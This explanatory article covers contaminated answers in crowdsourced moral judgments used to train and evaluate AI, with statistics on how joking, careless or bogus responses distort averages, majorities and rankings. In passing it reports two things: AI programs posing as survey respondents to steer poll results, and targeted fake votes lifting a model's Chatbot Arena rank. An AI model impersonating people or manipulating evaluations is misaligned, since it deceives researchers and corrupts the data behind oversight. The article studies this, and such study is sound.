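# Insincere and careless answers in the crowdsourced moral judgments used to align AI systems

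## How moral judgments are collected from crowds and used in AI systems

Crowdsourced moral judgments are answers to moral questions that researchers and AI developers gather from many people, usually online, to test an AI system or shape how it behaves. Respondents may have to choose which of two groups of pedestrians a driverless car should spare, rate how harmful a request to a chatbot is, or pick the better of two chatbot responses. The researchers then combine the answers into an average, a majority verdict or a ranking, and treat the result as a measure of what people think.

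That last step assumes that each answer reflects what the respondent actually thinks. But some respondents joke, answer without reading the question, exaggerate to move the result toward their own view, or let a machine answer for them. Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades, and AI developers have faced it since they began asking crowds about right and wrong.

### One judgment, from question to use

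For *PluriHarms*, a dataset from January 2026, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) gathered 100 ratings for each of 150 requests that someone might type to a chatbot, 15,000 ratings in all. A respondent reads a request, for example a question about which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents, and moves a slider to rate how harmful it is. A harmless request (today's weather in Seattle) marks 0 on the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marks 100. Each rating makes up one hundredth of a request's average. Together the ratings form a benchmark, a fixed test for AI models. A safety model does well on it if its predictions are close to people's ratings.

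The same opinion can enter an AI system in other forms. A developer may show the respondent two responses to the self-harm question, one that answers it and one that declines, and record which the respondent prefers. Such records are preference data, usually called human feedback when they concern a model's responses and are used to train that model. Developers often use human feedback to build a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which responses people will prefer and then scores new responses during training. An organisation may also ask the public to vote on general statements about, for example, whether a chatbot should ever discuss methods of self-harm, and write the popular ones into a list of principles for the model to follow.

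### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection, the Moral Machine, began in June 2016 as a website. Visitors saw two pictures of a driverless car that had lost its brakes. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other, it swerved and killed another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a session of 13 dilemmas. Two dealt with each of six contrasts (humans or pets, more people or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, high or low social status), and one was entirely random. The software also randomly varied whether saving a group required a swerve, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

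Visitors could play as many sessions as they wished or leave in the middle of one. At the end, the site compared their choices with everyone else's in a summary they could share with friends. It also offered an optional survey about age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. By the time of publication, Awad and colleagues had collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and 492,921 people had filled in the survey. Visitors chose for themselves whether to take part, and many came after the site went viral. All 13 questions in a session were dilemmas, so there was no attention check, a question with a known right answer that catches people who are not reading.

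To turn the clicks into a weight for each feature, the team estimated the average marginal component effect (AMCE). The AMCE is the change in an option's chance of winning when one feature of it changes, averaged over all the other features. For age:

AMCE = P(respondent spares the group, if younger) − P(respondent spares the group, if older)

The estimated difference between the probabilities of sparing the younger and the older side was 0.49, with a standard error of 0.0008. Respondents spare exactly one side in each age dilemma, so the two probabilities must add up to 1, which makes them about 0.745 for the younger side and 0.255 for the older. The estimated preference for letting the car stay on course was only 0.06.

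An AMCE is an average over decisions, so it does not show how many people hold a preference. It would be 0.5 if half of all respondents always spared the young and the other half ignored age, but also if every respondent favoured the young in three dilemmas out of four. The estimate relies on the assumptions that the software assigned the features at random and that respondents would answer a dilemma the same way wherever it came in the session and whichever way round the options stood. None of these assumptions concerns sincerity. Random assignment makes the comparison between young and old characters fair, but it does not ensure that respondents meant their answers.

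Awad and colleagues relied mainly on aggregate patterns as evidence of the data's quality. Countries fell into clusters that resemble known cultural groupings, and countries culturally distant from the United States also tended to differ from it in their Moral Machine preferences. Pure noise would not produce such patterns, so a good part of the clicks must carry information. But the patterns would survive if the same fraction of visitors in every country clicked at random, so they set no tight limit on how large that fraction was.

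The purpose of the answers was never quite settled. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, wrote that policymakers should know the public's preferences but that the responses alone are not sufficient to inform the programming of vehicles. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, cite two projects that went further and used Moral Machine data to train models that predict and simulate individual and group judgments.

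### Paid respondents

Most of the later collections relied on paid workers. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had to pass a qualification test before writing scenarios. Other workers then relabelled each example, and for justice, duty and everyday morality the team kept an example only if at least four out of five agreed. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The team kept only stories with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement.

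This kind of rule removes many careless labels, because people who click at random seldom agree. It also removes every question on which thoughtful people differ. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this. They wanted clear-cut cases and avoided subjects like mercy killing and capital punishment. Unusually, for the well-being examples, they asked workers to rank situations from the perspective of a typical person in the United States, so a sincere answer was a guess about other people rather than a statement of the worker's own taste.

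Answers collected for one project are often reused in another. Delphi, a model released in 2021, gives a moral verdict on any situation that a user types in. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combined five existing datasets, including ETHICS. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a critique of Delphi, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out that all five drew at least partly on Reddit and on Mechanical Turk workers, and that the workers whose backgrounds are known were overwhelmingly white and based in the United States. The Delphi team also collected answers of its own, asking three workers whether a judgment written by the model was plausible and taking the majority view. If the first team misses a false answer, a team that reuses the data has little chance of finding out who gave it or how.

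PRISM, a dataset collected in late 2023, links each rating to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a platform that supplies paid research participants, and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Respondents first described their background and values, and were asked not to let an AI write the text. They then held six conversations with chatbots: two on anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the respondent rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not display it. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings. Kirk and colleagues wanted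 to record disagreement, so they gave no guidance on what makes a response good, which means nobody can mark a rating as wrong.

PluriHarms shares that aim but used more screening. Li and colleagues gave 202 people in the United States, also from Prolific, a short test of English and reading comprehension. All of them passed, and 108 went on to the main task, which paid $15 an hour and took a median of 65 minutes. In three attention checks, they had to set the slider within a stated range, and the team dropped the eight people who failed any check. Six further requests had an obvious answer. Respondents gave the plainly harmful ones an average of 92 and the plainly harmless ones an average of 7, so the group as a whole was reading the requests. It is harder to tell whether each person took the same care with the contested requests, because a hasty answer to those looks much like a considered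 one.

The reasons people take part suggest why their answers might be unreliable. A visitor to a free game loses nothing by giving a shocking answer. A paid worker earns more per hour by hurrying, but has some reason to look diligent.

### How developers use human judgments now

Two AI companies have asked the public about their models' rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the principles with broad support into a written "constitution" and trained an experimental model on it. OpenAI's collective alignment work of 2025 started from an existing document, the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI had about 1,000 people in several countries judge responses to contentious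 requests, and looked for places where their judgments conflicted with the document. Respondents in exercises like these know that their answers may change a product, which gives those with strong opinions a motive to overstate them.

Human feedback is now one of several signals used in ordinary training. Another is AI feedback, where a model compares responses in place of a person, often using written principles. When a result can be checked, as with a program that must pass tests or a calculation with a known answer, software can assign the reward. Contested moral questions have no agreed answer to check against, so developers still depend on human judgments, or on an AI judge whose principles people wrote and whose verdicts someone has to compare with human ones.

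In *PRISM-X*, published in May 2026, Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 of the PRISM respondents two years after the original study. They had trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the pooled PRISM ratings. The returning respondents, who did not know which model was which, preferred it to the same model without that training, so a few tens of thousands of slider movements were enough to change a model in a way people noticed. The team also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, simulate each respondent. The simulated respondents put the models in roughly the right overall order but matched individual judgments far less well than the respondents matched their own. A newer model might do better, but for now the result is a reason not to treat AI feedback as a clean replacement for a contaminated human sample, at least when the aim is to learn what particular people think.

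### From choices to scores

Human feedback usually arrives as choices between two options, while training needs a score for each option. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every option a score *s* and supposes that the chance of a respondent choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent. Applying the formula in reverse to the 74.5 per cent from the Moral Machine's age dilemmas gives a gap of about 1.07. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

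A developer fits the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, a neural network produces the scores, and training reduces −log P(A beats B) over all pairs in which a respondent chose A. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a model this way on the well-being rankings in ETHICS. It gave different scores to two descriptions of the same cup, 0.2 for "My cup is half full" and −1.7 for "My cup is half empty". From this gap of 1.9, the model predicts that people would call the first more pleasant 87 per cent of the time.

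A reward model does the same for chatbot responses. Once trained, it can score any number of responses that no respondent ever saw, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. PRISM-X used a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which does without the separate reward model. There the score of a response *y* to a message *x* is

β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where π is the chatbot in training, π₀ is the chatbot as it was before, and β is a constant that controls how far the one may drift from the other. In words, the score measures how much likelier the chatbot has become to write that response. Training raises it for the responses people chose, relative to the ones they passed over.

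Either way, the model scores responses on a single scale for everybody. If respondents split evenly between two responses, the scores come out equal whether all the respondents were indifferent, two camps strongly disagreed, or nobody read the responses.

### What counts as a contaminated answer

A contaminated answer is one that does not report the respondent's own view of the question asked, because of joking, inattention, misreporting or automation. The contamination share, *c*, is the fraction of all collected answers that are contaminated.

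The definition covers several kinds of behaviour. A mischievous respondent, or joker, gives false and usually extreme answers for amusement. A careless respondent answers without reading or thinking enough to have a view. In motivated misreporting, the respondent has a view but knowingly gives a different answer to look good, show loyalty to a group or influence the result. In automated responding, a program, now often a language model, answers in the person's place. The non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question, is a borderline case because that person may read every word and mean no harm.

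Honest disagreement and uncertainty can look like insincere or careless answers in the data, but they are not contamination. Li and colleagues found that ratings in PluriHarms varied with who gave them. People with more experience of online abuse, for instance, tended to see more harm. Personal traits explained only about 2 per cent of the variance, against 27 per cent for the content of the requests, but random clicking alone is unlikely to produce such a systematic pattern. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a donated kidney, four changed their opinions during the interview and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. A lone rating of 95 where most people gave 20 could come from a joker, a careless clicker or someone with a settled view that few others share, and it is impossible to tell which from the rating alone.

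A faulty question can also spoil an answer given in good faith. Talat and colleagues note that Delphi's output on drinking soy milk despite a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is sound medical advice but hardly a moral judgment. The most thoroughly argued objection is to the Moral Machine. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that its dilemmas forced people to prefer one group to another and did not let them choose equal treatment. They asked people in the United States and Britain simplified versions of the questions. Half the respondents had to choose between two groups, and 87.7 per cent of them would save women rather than men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9 per cent did. In a separate study, 89.9 per cent preferred a car that ignores personal features such as age, gender and status to one that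 takes them into account.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray, answered that the third option was appealing partly because of its wording, since the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. When Bigman and Gray used a more neutral phrase in a follow-up study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues also reported unpublished data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who, after their dilemmas, had adjusted sliders on which the midpoint meant equal treatment. The preferences for saving humans, larger numbers, the young and the law-abiding stayed strong. The most common position on gender and fitness was equality, which is consistent with the weak effects in the main data. The slider answers clearly differed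 from the dilemma choices only on social status.

The sliders are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each began at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, and people tend to stay near a starting point. The dispute over age remains open, since about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted children and the elderly treated alike, and the slider users mostly did not. Bigman and Gray's design is hard to fault on the narrower question of what caused the gap over gender. They removed 647 people, about a fifth of the sample, for failing attention checks, and randomly assigned respondents to one form of the question or the other. Any insincere or careless respondents who remained should therefore have been about equally common in both groups. The different options caused the gap in the answers, and more screening of respondents would not have closed it.

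## How false answers move an average, a majority and a ranking

Developers who crowdsource moral judgments usually want a single figure, such as the share of people who find an act acceptable, rather than a comparison between two randomly assigned groups like the one in Bigman and Gray's experiment. An insincere or careless answer counts towards that figure as much as a sincere, careful one.

### The mixture formula

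Let *p* be the share of sincere respondents who choose an option, *c* the contamination share, and *q* the share of contaminated answers that land on that option. The collected answers are a mixture of the two groups, so

observed share = (1 − c)p + cq

and the bias, which is the observed share minus *p*, is

bias = c(q − p)

Suppose that 30 per cent of sincere respondents approve of something and that 10 per cent of all answers are false. The observed approval rate is 37 per cent if every false answer is an approval, 27 per cent if none is, and 30 per cent if the false answers split the same way as the sincere ones.

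Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) flagged 7 per cent of respondents in a crowdsourced American poll as bogus. They had reported living abroad, repeatedly given answers that did not match the question, taken the survey more than once or approved of everything. Including them raised President Trump's approval rating from 31 to 35 per cent. The formula puts *q* at about 0.88, though Pew rounded its figures, so anything from 0.75 to 1 is possible. In two other online polls in the study, dropping the bogus respondents did not change the share who trusted one party over the other on the economy, a question on which someone who approves of everything has no obvious choice.

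People who answered too fast or failed an attention check also had little effect on the results of some questions. Between 51 and 58 per cent of them approved of the 2010 health care law, compared with 56 per cent of the whole sample. Among people who repeatedly gave answers that did not match the question, 80 per cent approved of it.

The formula measures bias relative to the sincere respondents, who may themselves be unrepresentative. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, studied a November 2024 poll of 11,114 Americans in which bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump. The poll overstated Democratic support, and screening out suspected bogus respondents made that error slightly worse because their false reports of voting for Trump had been offsetting part of it.

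### Rare views and scales

Suppose a survey asks whether it is acceptable for a driverless car to deliberately aim at a pedestrian. If 1 per cent of sincere respondents say "yes" and 6 per cent of all answers are coin flips, the sincere respondents contribute 0.94 × 1 = 0.94 percentage points of "yes" and the coin flips contribute 0.06 × 50 = 3 points. The observed share of "yes" is 3.9 per cent, about three quarters of which comes from coin flips.

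Errors on a rare view do not cancel out, because nearly everyone's true answer is "no", so nearly every wrong answer is a "yes". StatsChat's *Measurement error and rare events* (2012) uses the example of a question about alien abduction. If the pollster records the wrong answer for 1 per cent of people, the estimate comes out about one percentage point too high. With the pedestrian question, the estimate would fall only from 1 to 0.94 per cent if the contaminated answers were all "no", but would rise to 6.9 per cent if they were all "yes".

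When researchers invent a claim, they can assume that *p* is close to zero, so the observed share is roughly *cq*. *The Lizardman constant*, by Stafford, describes a survey in which Ross and colleagues asked just over 1,000 Australians whether Canada's armed forces were secretly developing an army of giant, super-intelligent raccoons. About 10 per cent said they believed it. This could happen if 20 per cent of answers were contaminated and chosen at random, or if 10 per cent were contaminated and all of those were "yes". Even though *p* is almost certainly near zero here, *c* and *q* can't be estimated separately from the result.

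Rating scales can make the problem worse. Suppose a question asks how justified an act of violence is, with five options from "not at all" to "completely", and an analyst counts everything above "not at all" as approval. Four of the five options then count, so *q* is 80 per cent for random answers. If 2 per cent of sincere respondents approve and 10 per cent of answers are random, the observed share is 1.8 + 8 = 9.8 per cent, almost five times the true share. The same people would have produced 6.8 per cent on a yes/no question. Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024), in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents*, reanalysed recent studies of American support for political violence and found less support than the published estimates once they accounted for disengaged respondents.

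The formula also works for an average rating, with the mean sincere rating in place of *p* and the mean contaminated rating in place of *q*. If 10 per cent of answers are random positions on a slider from 0 to 100, a harmless request that sincere respondents all rate 0 gets an average of 5.

The average ratings in PluriHarms put a rough upper limit on the share of answers that ignored the content of the request. Plainly harmful requests averaged 92 and plainly harmless ones 7, a gap of 85 points. Sincere averages can differ by at most 100 points, and ratings that ignore the content add nothing to the gap, so at most 15 per cent of the answers to those requests can have been of that kind. The real share was probably well below that, since many sincere people avoid the ends of a slider.

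### Majorities and weak preferences

Random answers to a two-way question move the majority's share towards 50 per cent but do not, on average, move it below 50. If 55 per cent of sincere respondents favour an option and a tenth of all answers are random, the observed share is 54.5 per cent.

Contaminated answers that all oppose the majority can reverse it, and the narrower the majority, the fewer it takes. Out of 1,000 sincere respondents, a 55 per cent majority means 550 against 450. A hundred false answers for the losing side produce a tie, and 100 out of 1,100 is 9.1 per cent. With a 51 per cent majority the gap is only 20 people, so a contamination share of about 2 per cent is enough. In general the majority flips when

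c > 1 − 0.5/p

Election polls are often close enough for a small number of false answers to change the apparent leader. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, calculated that between 10 and 52 AI-generated respondents favouring one candidate could have done this in seven national polls, which had an average of 1,599 people.

False answers can reverse a weak preference that everybody shares as easily as a narrow majority. If every sincere visitor to the Moral Machine saved the fit rather than the unfit in 52 per cent of dilemmas, jokers who always killed the fit could reverse the result with 4 per cent of the answers. An average marginal component effect (AMCE) gives more weight to strong preferences, so its sign can differ from the majority's preference, as *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*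 (2026) notes. A joker who looks at only one feature therefore has more influence on that feature's AMCE than a sincere respondent who weighs several.

Some of the Moral Machine's estimates could withstand far more contamination than others. If sincere visitors were indifferent to a feature and every contaminated click favoured the same side, the AMCE would equal *c*, the contaminated share of all clicks. One-sided clicks could therefore have produced the entire 0.06 preference for staying on course if they made up 6 per cent of the total, but would have had to make up 49 per cent to produce the 0.49 preference for sparing the young. There is no sign that visitors clicked in this way, but the finding about age would be very hard to explain as contamination, unlike the finding about staying on course.

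### Panels of three or five

Many datasets have only a handful of judgments per item. The Delphi team, for instance, took the majority view of three workers. On a panel that small, chance alone often produces the wrong verdict. Suppose 70 per cent of people would call a judgment plausible. Three sincere respondents drawn at random return that verdict with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

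so they get it wrong 21.6 per cent of the time. If a tenth of all answers are random, each answer has a 68 per cent chance of being "plausible", and the error rate rises to 24.2 per cent. If the contaminated answers are all "implausible", it rises to 30.9 per cent. Panels of five do better, with error rates of 16.3, 19.1 and 26.7 per cent in the same three situations.

Panels that contain a contaminated answer are less reliable than these averages. When *c* is 10 per cent, 27 per cent of three-person panels contain at least one. If one of the three respondents flips a coin, the panel is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single sincere respondent. If one always opposes the common view, the panel is right only when both of the others hold that view, which happens 49 per cent of the time.

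Under a stricter rule, such as the four-out-of-five agreement that ETHICS required in several categories, false answers mostly cause items to be dropped rather than mislabelled. Where 90 per cent of people share a view, at least four of five sincere workers will give it 92 per cent of the time. If a tenth of answers are random, this falls to 85 per cent, and only about one item in 600 passes with the wrong label.

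### More answers, and weighted answers

A larger sample reduces errors due to chance but not the bias *c*(*q* − *p*). In the pedestrian example, the truth is 1 per cent. With 1,000 answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.7 to 5.1 per cent. With 100,000, it runs from 3.8 to 4.1 per cent, so the extra answers only make a wrong figure look more certain. The Moral Machine's standard error for age was 0.0008, but if 1 per cent of clicks had been random, they would have shifted the estimate by about 0.005, six times as much.

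Researchers with large samples may also be tempted to study small groups. Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, imagine a survey of 19,500 American citizens and 500 non-citizens. If one citizen in a thousand ticks the wrong box, about 19 citizens are counted as non-citizens. About 70 per cent of citizens vote, so about 13 of the 519 apparent non-citizens will seem to have voted even if no real non-citizen did. The same error rate among the 492,921 people who filled in the Moral Machine's survey would put nearly 500 of them in the wrong group.

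More data cannot solve the problem because the observed share is one number and the formula has three unknowns. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, worked out what an analyst can still conclude. If the contamination share is at most λ, the share among sincere respondents must lie between

(observed − λ)/(1 − λ) and observed/(1 − λ)

and of course between 0 and 1. For an observed majority of 52 per cent and a λ of 10 per cent, the range is 46.7 to 57.8 per cent, so the majority may not be real. If the analyst also wants to include what the contaminated respondents would have said had they been sincere, and cannot assume they resemble the others, the range widens to 42 to 62 per cent. The value of λ has to come from outside the answers. Horowitz and Manski quote a statistics textbook that put gross errors at 1 to 10 per cent of routine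 data.

Weighting can raise the share of false answers in a survey. When pollsters reach too few people from a group, they give each of that group's answers more weight. In Stafford's example, people aged 18 to 24 are 9 per cent of the population but 1 per cent of the sample, so each of their answers counts nine times. A survey of 1,000 people would include ten of them. If two of the ten jokingly claim a view that nobody holds, weighting raises that view's share from 0.2 per cent to 1.8 per cent.

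The groups that get extra weight may also have the largest share of insincere respondents. In an experiment described in Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 12 per cent of respondents under 30 claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. So did 24 per cent of those who described themselves as Hispanic, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Mercer thinks that many insincere respondents falsely claim to belong to these groups. If so, weighting by age may give extra weight to people who are not young. Weighting also does not correct the answers themselves. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) reports better estimates after correcting for errors related to age as well as for the make-up of the sample.

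### Differences and rankings

Suppose 80 per cent of sincere respondents in one country and 75 per cent in another would spare the younger group. If a tenth of answers in both countries are random, the observed shares are 77 and 72.5 per cent. The difference shrinks from 5 points to 4.5, but the order stays the same. If instead a quarter of the answers are random in the first country and a twentieth in the second, the observed shares are 72.5 and 73.75 per cent, and the order reverses. Contamination that differs between groups can also make them appear to differ when their sincere answers do not.

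A random answer to a two-way choice matches the respondent's real preference half the time. If a share *c* of answers is random, the effect is therefore the same as a swapping error, τ, of *c*/2, where τ is the probability that the recorded choice is the opposite of the real preference. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, showed that swapping error unrelated to people's preferences multiplies every average marginal component effect (AMCE) by 1 − 2τ. They repeated eight published experiments in which respondents chose between two profiles with randomly varied features, much as in the Moral Machine. Respondents who faced the same choice again a few moments later gave the same answer only 77 per cent of the time on average.

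Agreement of 75 per cent implies that τ is about 0.15, which would make a true AMCE of 0.70 appear as 0.49. Much of this error came from people who had passed an attention check, so carelessness does not explain all of it. The error shrinks effects predictably only if it is random. Clayton and colleagues warn that an adversary who could choose which 15 per cent of answers to reverse could produce almost any bias.

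Random answers shrink the gap between two responses' Bradley–Terry scores most when people nearly all agree, which makes a near-unanimous moral judgment look more like a contested one. If 98 per cent of people prefer one response to another, the gap is 3.9. If a tenth of the answers are random, the observed share falls to 93.2 per cent and the gap to 2.6, a third smaller. For the Moral Machine's 74.5 per cent, the same share of random answers reduces the gap only from 1.07 to 0.95.

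Even random answers can change a ranking of many options, because neighbouring options often have nearly equal scores. Zhao, Rush and Goyal tested this in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), using 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare responses from two unnamed models. They assumed that the original votes were sincere, replaced 10 per cent with random ones and recalculated the ranks of three of the 64 models. One rose five places, one fell five and the third did not move, which looks like chance reshuffling of close competitors. When they instead replaced 10 per cent with votes for the model being tested, all three rose by at least four places.

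### What each kind of contamination looks like

The size of *q* depends on why people give false answers and on the options they are given. Mercer reports that inattentive respondents favour options near the top of a list and that bogus respondents tend to say "yes". Westwood's AI respondent refused to endorse two statements on a scale measuring desire for chaos, probably because of its safety training, so answers from such a program would make antisocial views look rarer than they are. The other patterns in the table are what one would expect from the respondents' motives. When several kinds of false answer occur together, the overall *q* is the average of their *q* values, weighted by how common each kind is.

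| Kind of contamination | Expected *q* | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | Equal for all options: 1/2 with two, 1/5 with five | Inflates rare views and shrinks differences |
| Choosing by position | Near 1 for the top option; like random clicking if the order varies at random | Favours whatever comes first in a fixed list |
| Yes-saying | Near 1 for "yes" or "approve" | Inflates approval, with little effect on a choice between two parties |
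| Joking | Near 1 for the most shocking or absurd option | Inflates rare views |
| Misreporting to look good | Near 1 for the respectable answer | Hides unpopular views |
| Misreporting to show loyalty or steer the result | Near 1 for the favoured side, often with exaggerated ratings | Can reverse narrow majorities and move averages |
| Answering without a settled view | Uncertain: spread out, or concentrated on a middle or easy option | Makes opinion look firmer or more evenly divided than it is |
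| Answers written by AI | Near 0 for socially undesirable options; near 1 for any option its operator chooses | Hides antisocial views, or moves the result as the operator wishes |

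## Joking and mischievous answers

People who answer a survey as a joke usually give more than one false answer. A teenager who claims in a school survey to be seven feet tall may also claim to have three children, a cocaine habit and membership of a gang. *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders* (Robinson-Cimpian, 2014) defined mischievous responders as young people who give extreme, potentially untruthful answers to several questions. Because the same few people give the false answers each time, an analyst who compares two of the questions can find a link that those answers alone produced.

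### How jokes pile up in a small group

Suppose 10,000 people answer a survey and 100 of them are jokers. Among the sincere respondents, 200 belong to a minority group, and 5 per cent of both members and non-members have used a certain drug. All the jokers say they have used the drug, and half of them also claim to belong to the group.

| | Say they belong to the group | Say they do not |
|---|---|---|
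| Sincere respondents | 200 | 9,700 |
| Sincere respondents who have used the drug | 10 | 485 |
| Jokers, who all claim to have used it | 50 | 50 |
| Apparent rate of drug use | 60 of 250, or 24% | 535 of 9,750, or 5.5% |

Members of the group appear more than four times as likely as others to use the drug, although the true rates are equal. Half the jokers are counted as members and half as non-members, but they make up a fifth of the members and only about one in 200 of the non-members. Over the whole sample, they raise the reported rate of drug use from 5 per cent to just under 6. The same survey can therefore give a reasonable figure for the population and a badly wrong one for a minority.

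Random answers would cause a smaller error of the same kind. If the 100 had flipped a coin for each question, about 50 would still have been counted in the group, but only 25 of those would have reported using the drug. The group's apparent rate of drug use would have been 14 per cent.

### False adoptees and artificial limbs

Researchers usually need a second source of information about a person to identify joking answers. Add Health, a large American study of adolescents that began in the mid-1990s, provided one because it gave students a questionnaire at school, later interviewed a smaller sample of them at home, and also questioned parents.

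Fan, Miller and colleagues (2002), in *Questionnaire and Interview Inconsistencies Exaggerated Differences Between Adopted and Nonadopted Adolescents*, found that some students had probably lied at school about being adopted. These students also tended to give extreme answers about delinquency. An earlier article by members of the team therefore appeared to have substantially overstated the differences between adopted and other adolescents. According to MPR News' *'Mischievous responders' confound research on teens*, interviews with parents showed that 19 per cent of the students who said they were adopted were not, almost the same proportion as in the example above. Once the researchers left those students out, adopted teenagers no longer differed significantly from others in drug use, drinking or skipping school.

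The school questionnaire also asked whether students had used an artificial hand, arm, leg or foot for at least the past year. Add Health's codebook entry, *58. USES ARTIFICIAL ARM, LEG, HAND, FOOT*, lists 1,137 who said yes, or 1.36 per cent of the 83,759 valid answers. In the home interviews, only 0.12 per cent of 20,710 people said yes. The samples and wording differed, but if the home figure is roughly right, about nine in ten of the claims at school were false. MPR News reports that 99 per cent of the claims were false in a set of 253 students who had said they had an artificial limb.

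Some students who made a false claim may have ticked the wrong box by mistake. In *An Exploratory Study about Inaccuracy and Invalidity in Adolescent Self-Report Surveys*, Fan, Miller and colleagues (2006) therefore separated "jokesters", who gave false answers on purpose, from students who were careless or confused. The jokesters distorted some results considerably more than the other students did. Fan and colleagues thought jokesters might do little harm to studies of large groups but could seriously distort studies of adoptees, immigrants or disabled people.

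### Students who claim everything at once

Joseph Robinson-Cimpian and Dorothy Espelage's 2011 study covered more than 13,000 students at 30 Wisconsin schools. A reviewer asked how they could be sure that the students who said they were gay really were. Researchers can ask a parent whether a child is adopted, but they can hardly use the same check for whether a child is gay.

University of Illinois' *Analytic method uncovers pranksters who tamper with surveys* describes their solution, which was to look at the same students' other answers. They chose rare characteristics with no obvious connection to sexual orientation that a prankster might enjoy claiming, such as exceptional height or having two or more children. Of the students who said they were transgender, 41 per cent also said they were unusually tall or short, and the same proportion said they were in a gang.

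Robinson-Cimpian later turned this idea into a four-step sensitivity analysis, a way of testing how much a result depends on doubtful answers. In outline, the analyst

1. picks rare answers that should have nothing to do with membership of the group,
2. counts how many of them each respondent gave,
3. checks whether high counts are more common among people who claim to belong to the group, and
4. estimates the gap between the groups again without the respondents who have the highest counts.

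The 2014 paper applied the method to a 2012 online survey of 11,829 students at 22 Wisconsin high schools, using ten questions as the screen. More than 95 per cent of students gave fewer than two rare answers, and about 2 per cent gave three or more. If the ten answers had been equally rare and unrelated, only about 0.5 per cent would have given three or more, so the rare answers tended to come from the same students. Among students who described themselves as lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning (LGBQ), 11.7 per cent gave three or more, compared with 1.5 per cent of those who described themselves as heterosexual.

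These few potential jokers inflated the gap in recent cocaine or crack use between LGBQ and heterosexual students from 4 percentage points to 12, according to AERA's *Study* (2014), a press release from the journal's publisher. Leaving out everyone with three or more rare answers also cut the gap in frequent suicidal thoughts by more than two thirds. Among students who said they were transgender, the share reporting such thoughts fell from over 25 per cent to under 1 per cent.

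That last drop is steep enough to raise doubts about the screen as well as the answers. It would make frequent suicidal thoughts about as uncommon among transgender students as among their heterosexual classmates, which is hard to reconcile with other research. Because transgender students are a very small group, wrongly removing even a handful of troubled ones could produce such a result. Robinson-Cimpian accepted that the method would flag some sincere students and miss jokers who gave only one or two rare answers. But earlier studies had suggested that up to 12 per cent of young people answer untruthfully, so removing the top 2 per cent, or even 5, did not seem excessive.

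### Why some gaps shrink and others do not

Robinson-Cimpian, who now publishes as Cimpian, later studied the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs in high schools. *2017 YRBS Mischievous Responders* (Cimpian, 2019) describes an analysis by Cimpian and Jennifer Timmer that compared LGBQ and heterosexual students on 20 outcomes. They registered their methods in advance, so they could not choose a screen after seeing which gave the most striking result. Among boys, removing suspected jokers halved the gaps overall. It wholly or mostly eliminated the gaps in fighting at school, driving drunk, and using cocaine, heroin and ecstasy.

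The large reductions came from using machine learning to find unusual combinations of answers and then dropping the students whose answers were most suspicious. Keeping everyone and adjusting for suspicious answers in a regression changed almost nothing. Depending on the correction, jokers appear to explain most of the gap in drug use or hardly any of it.

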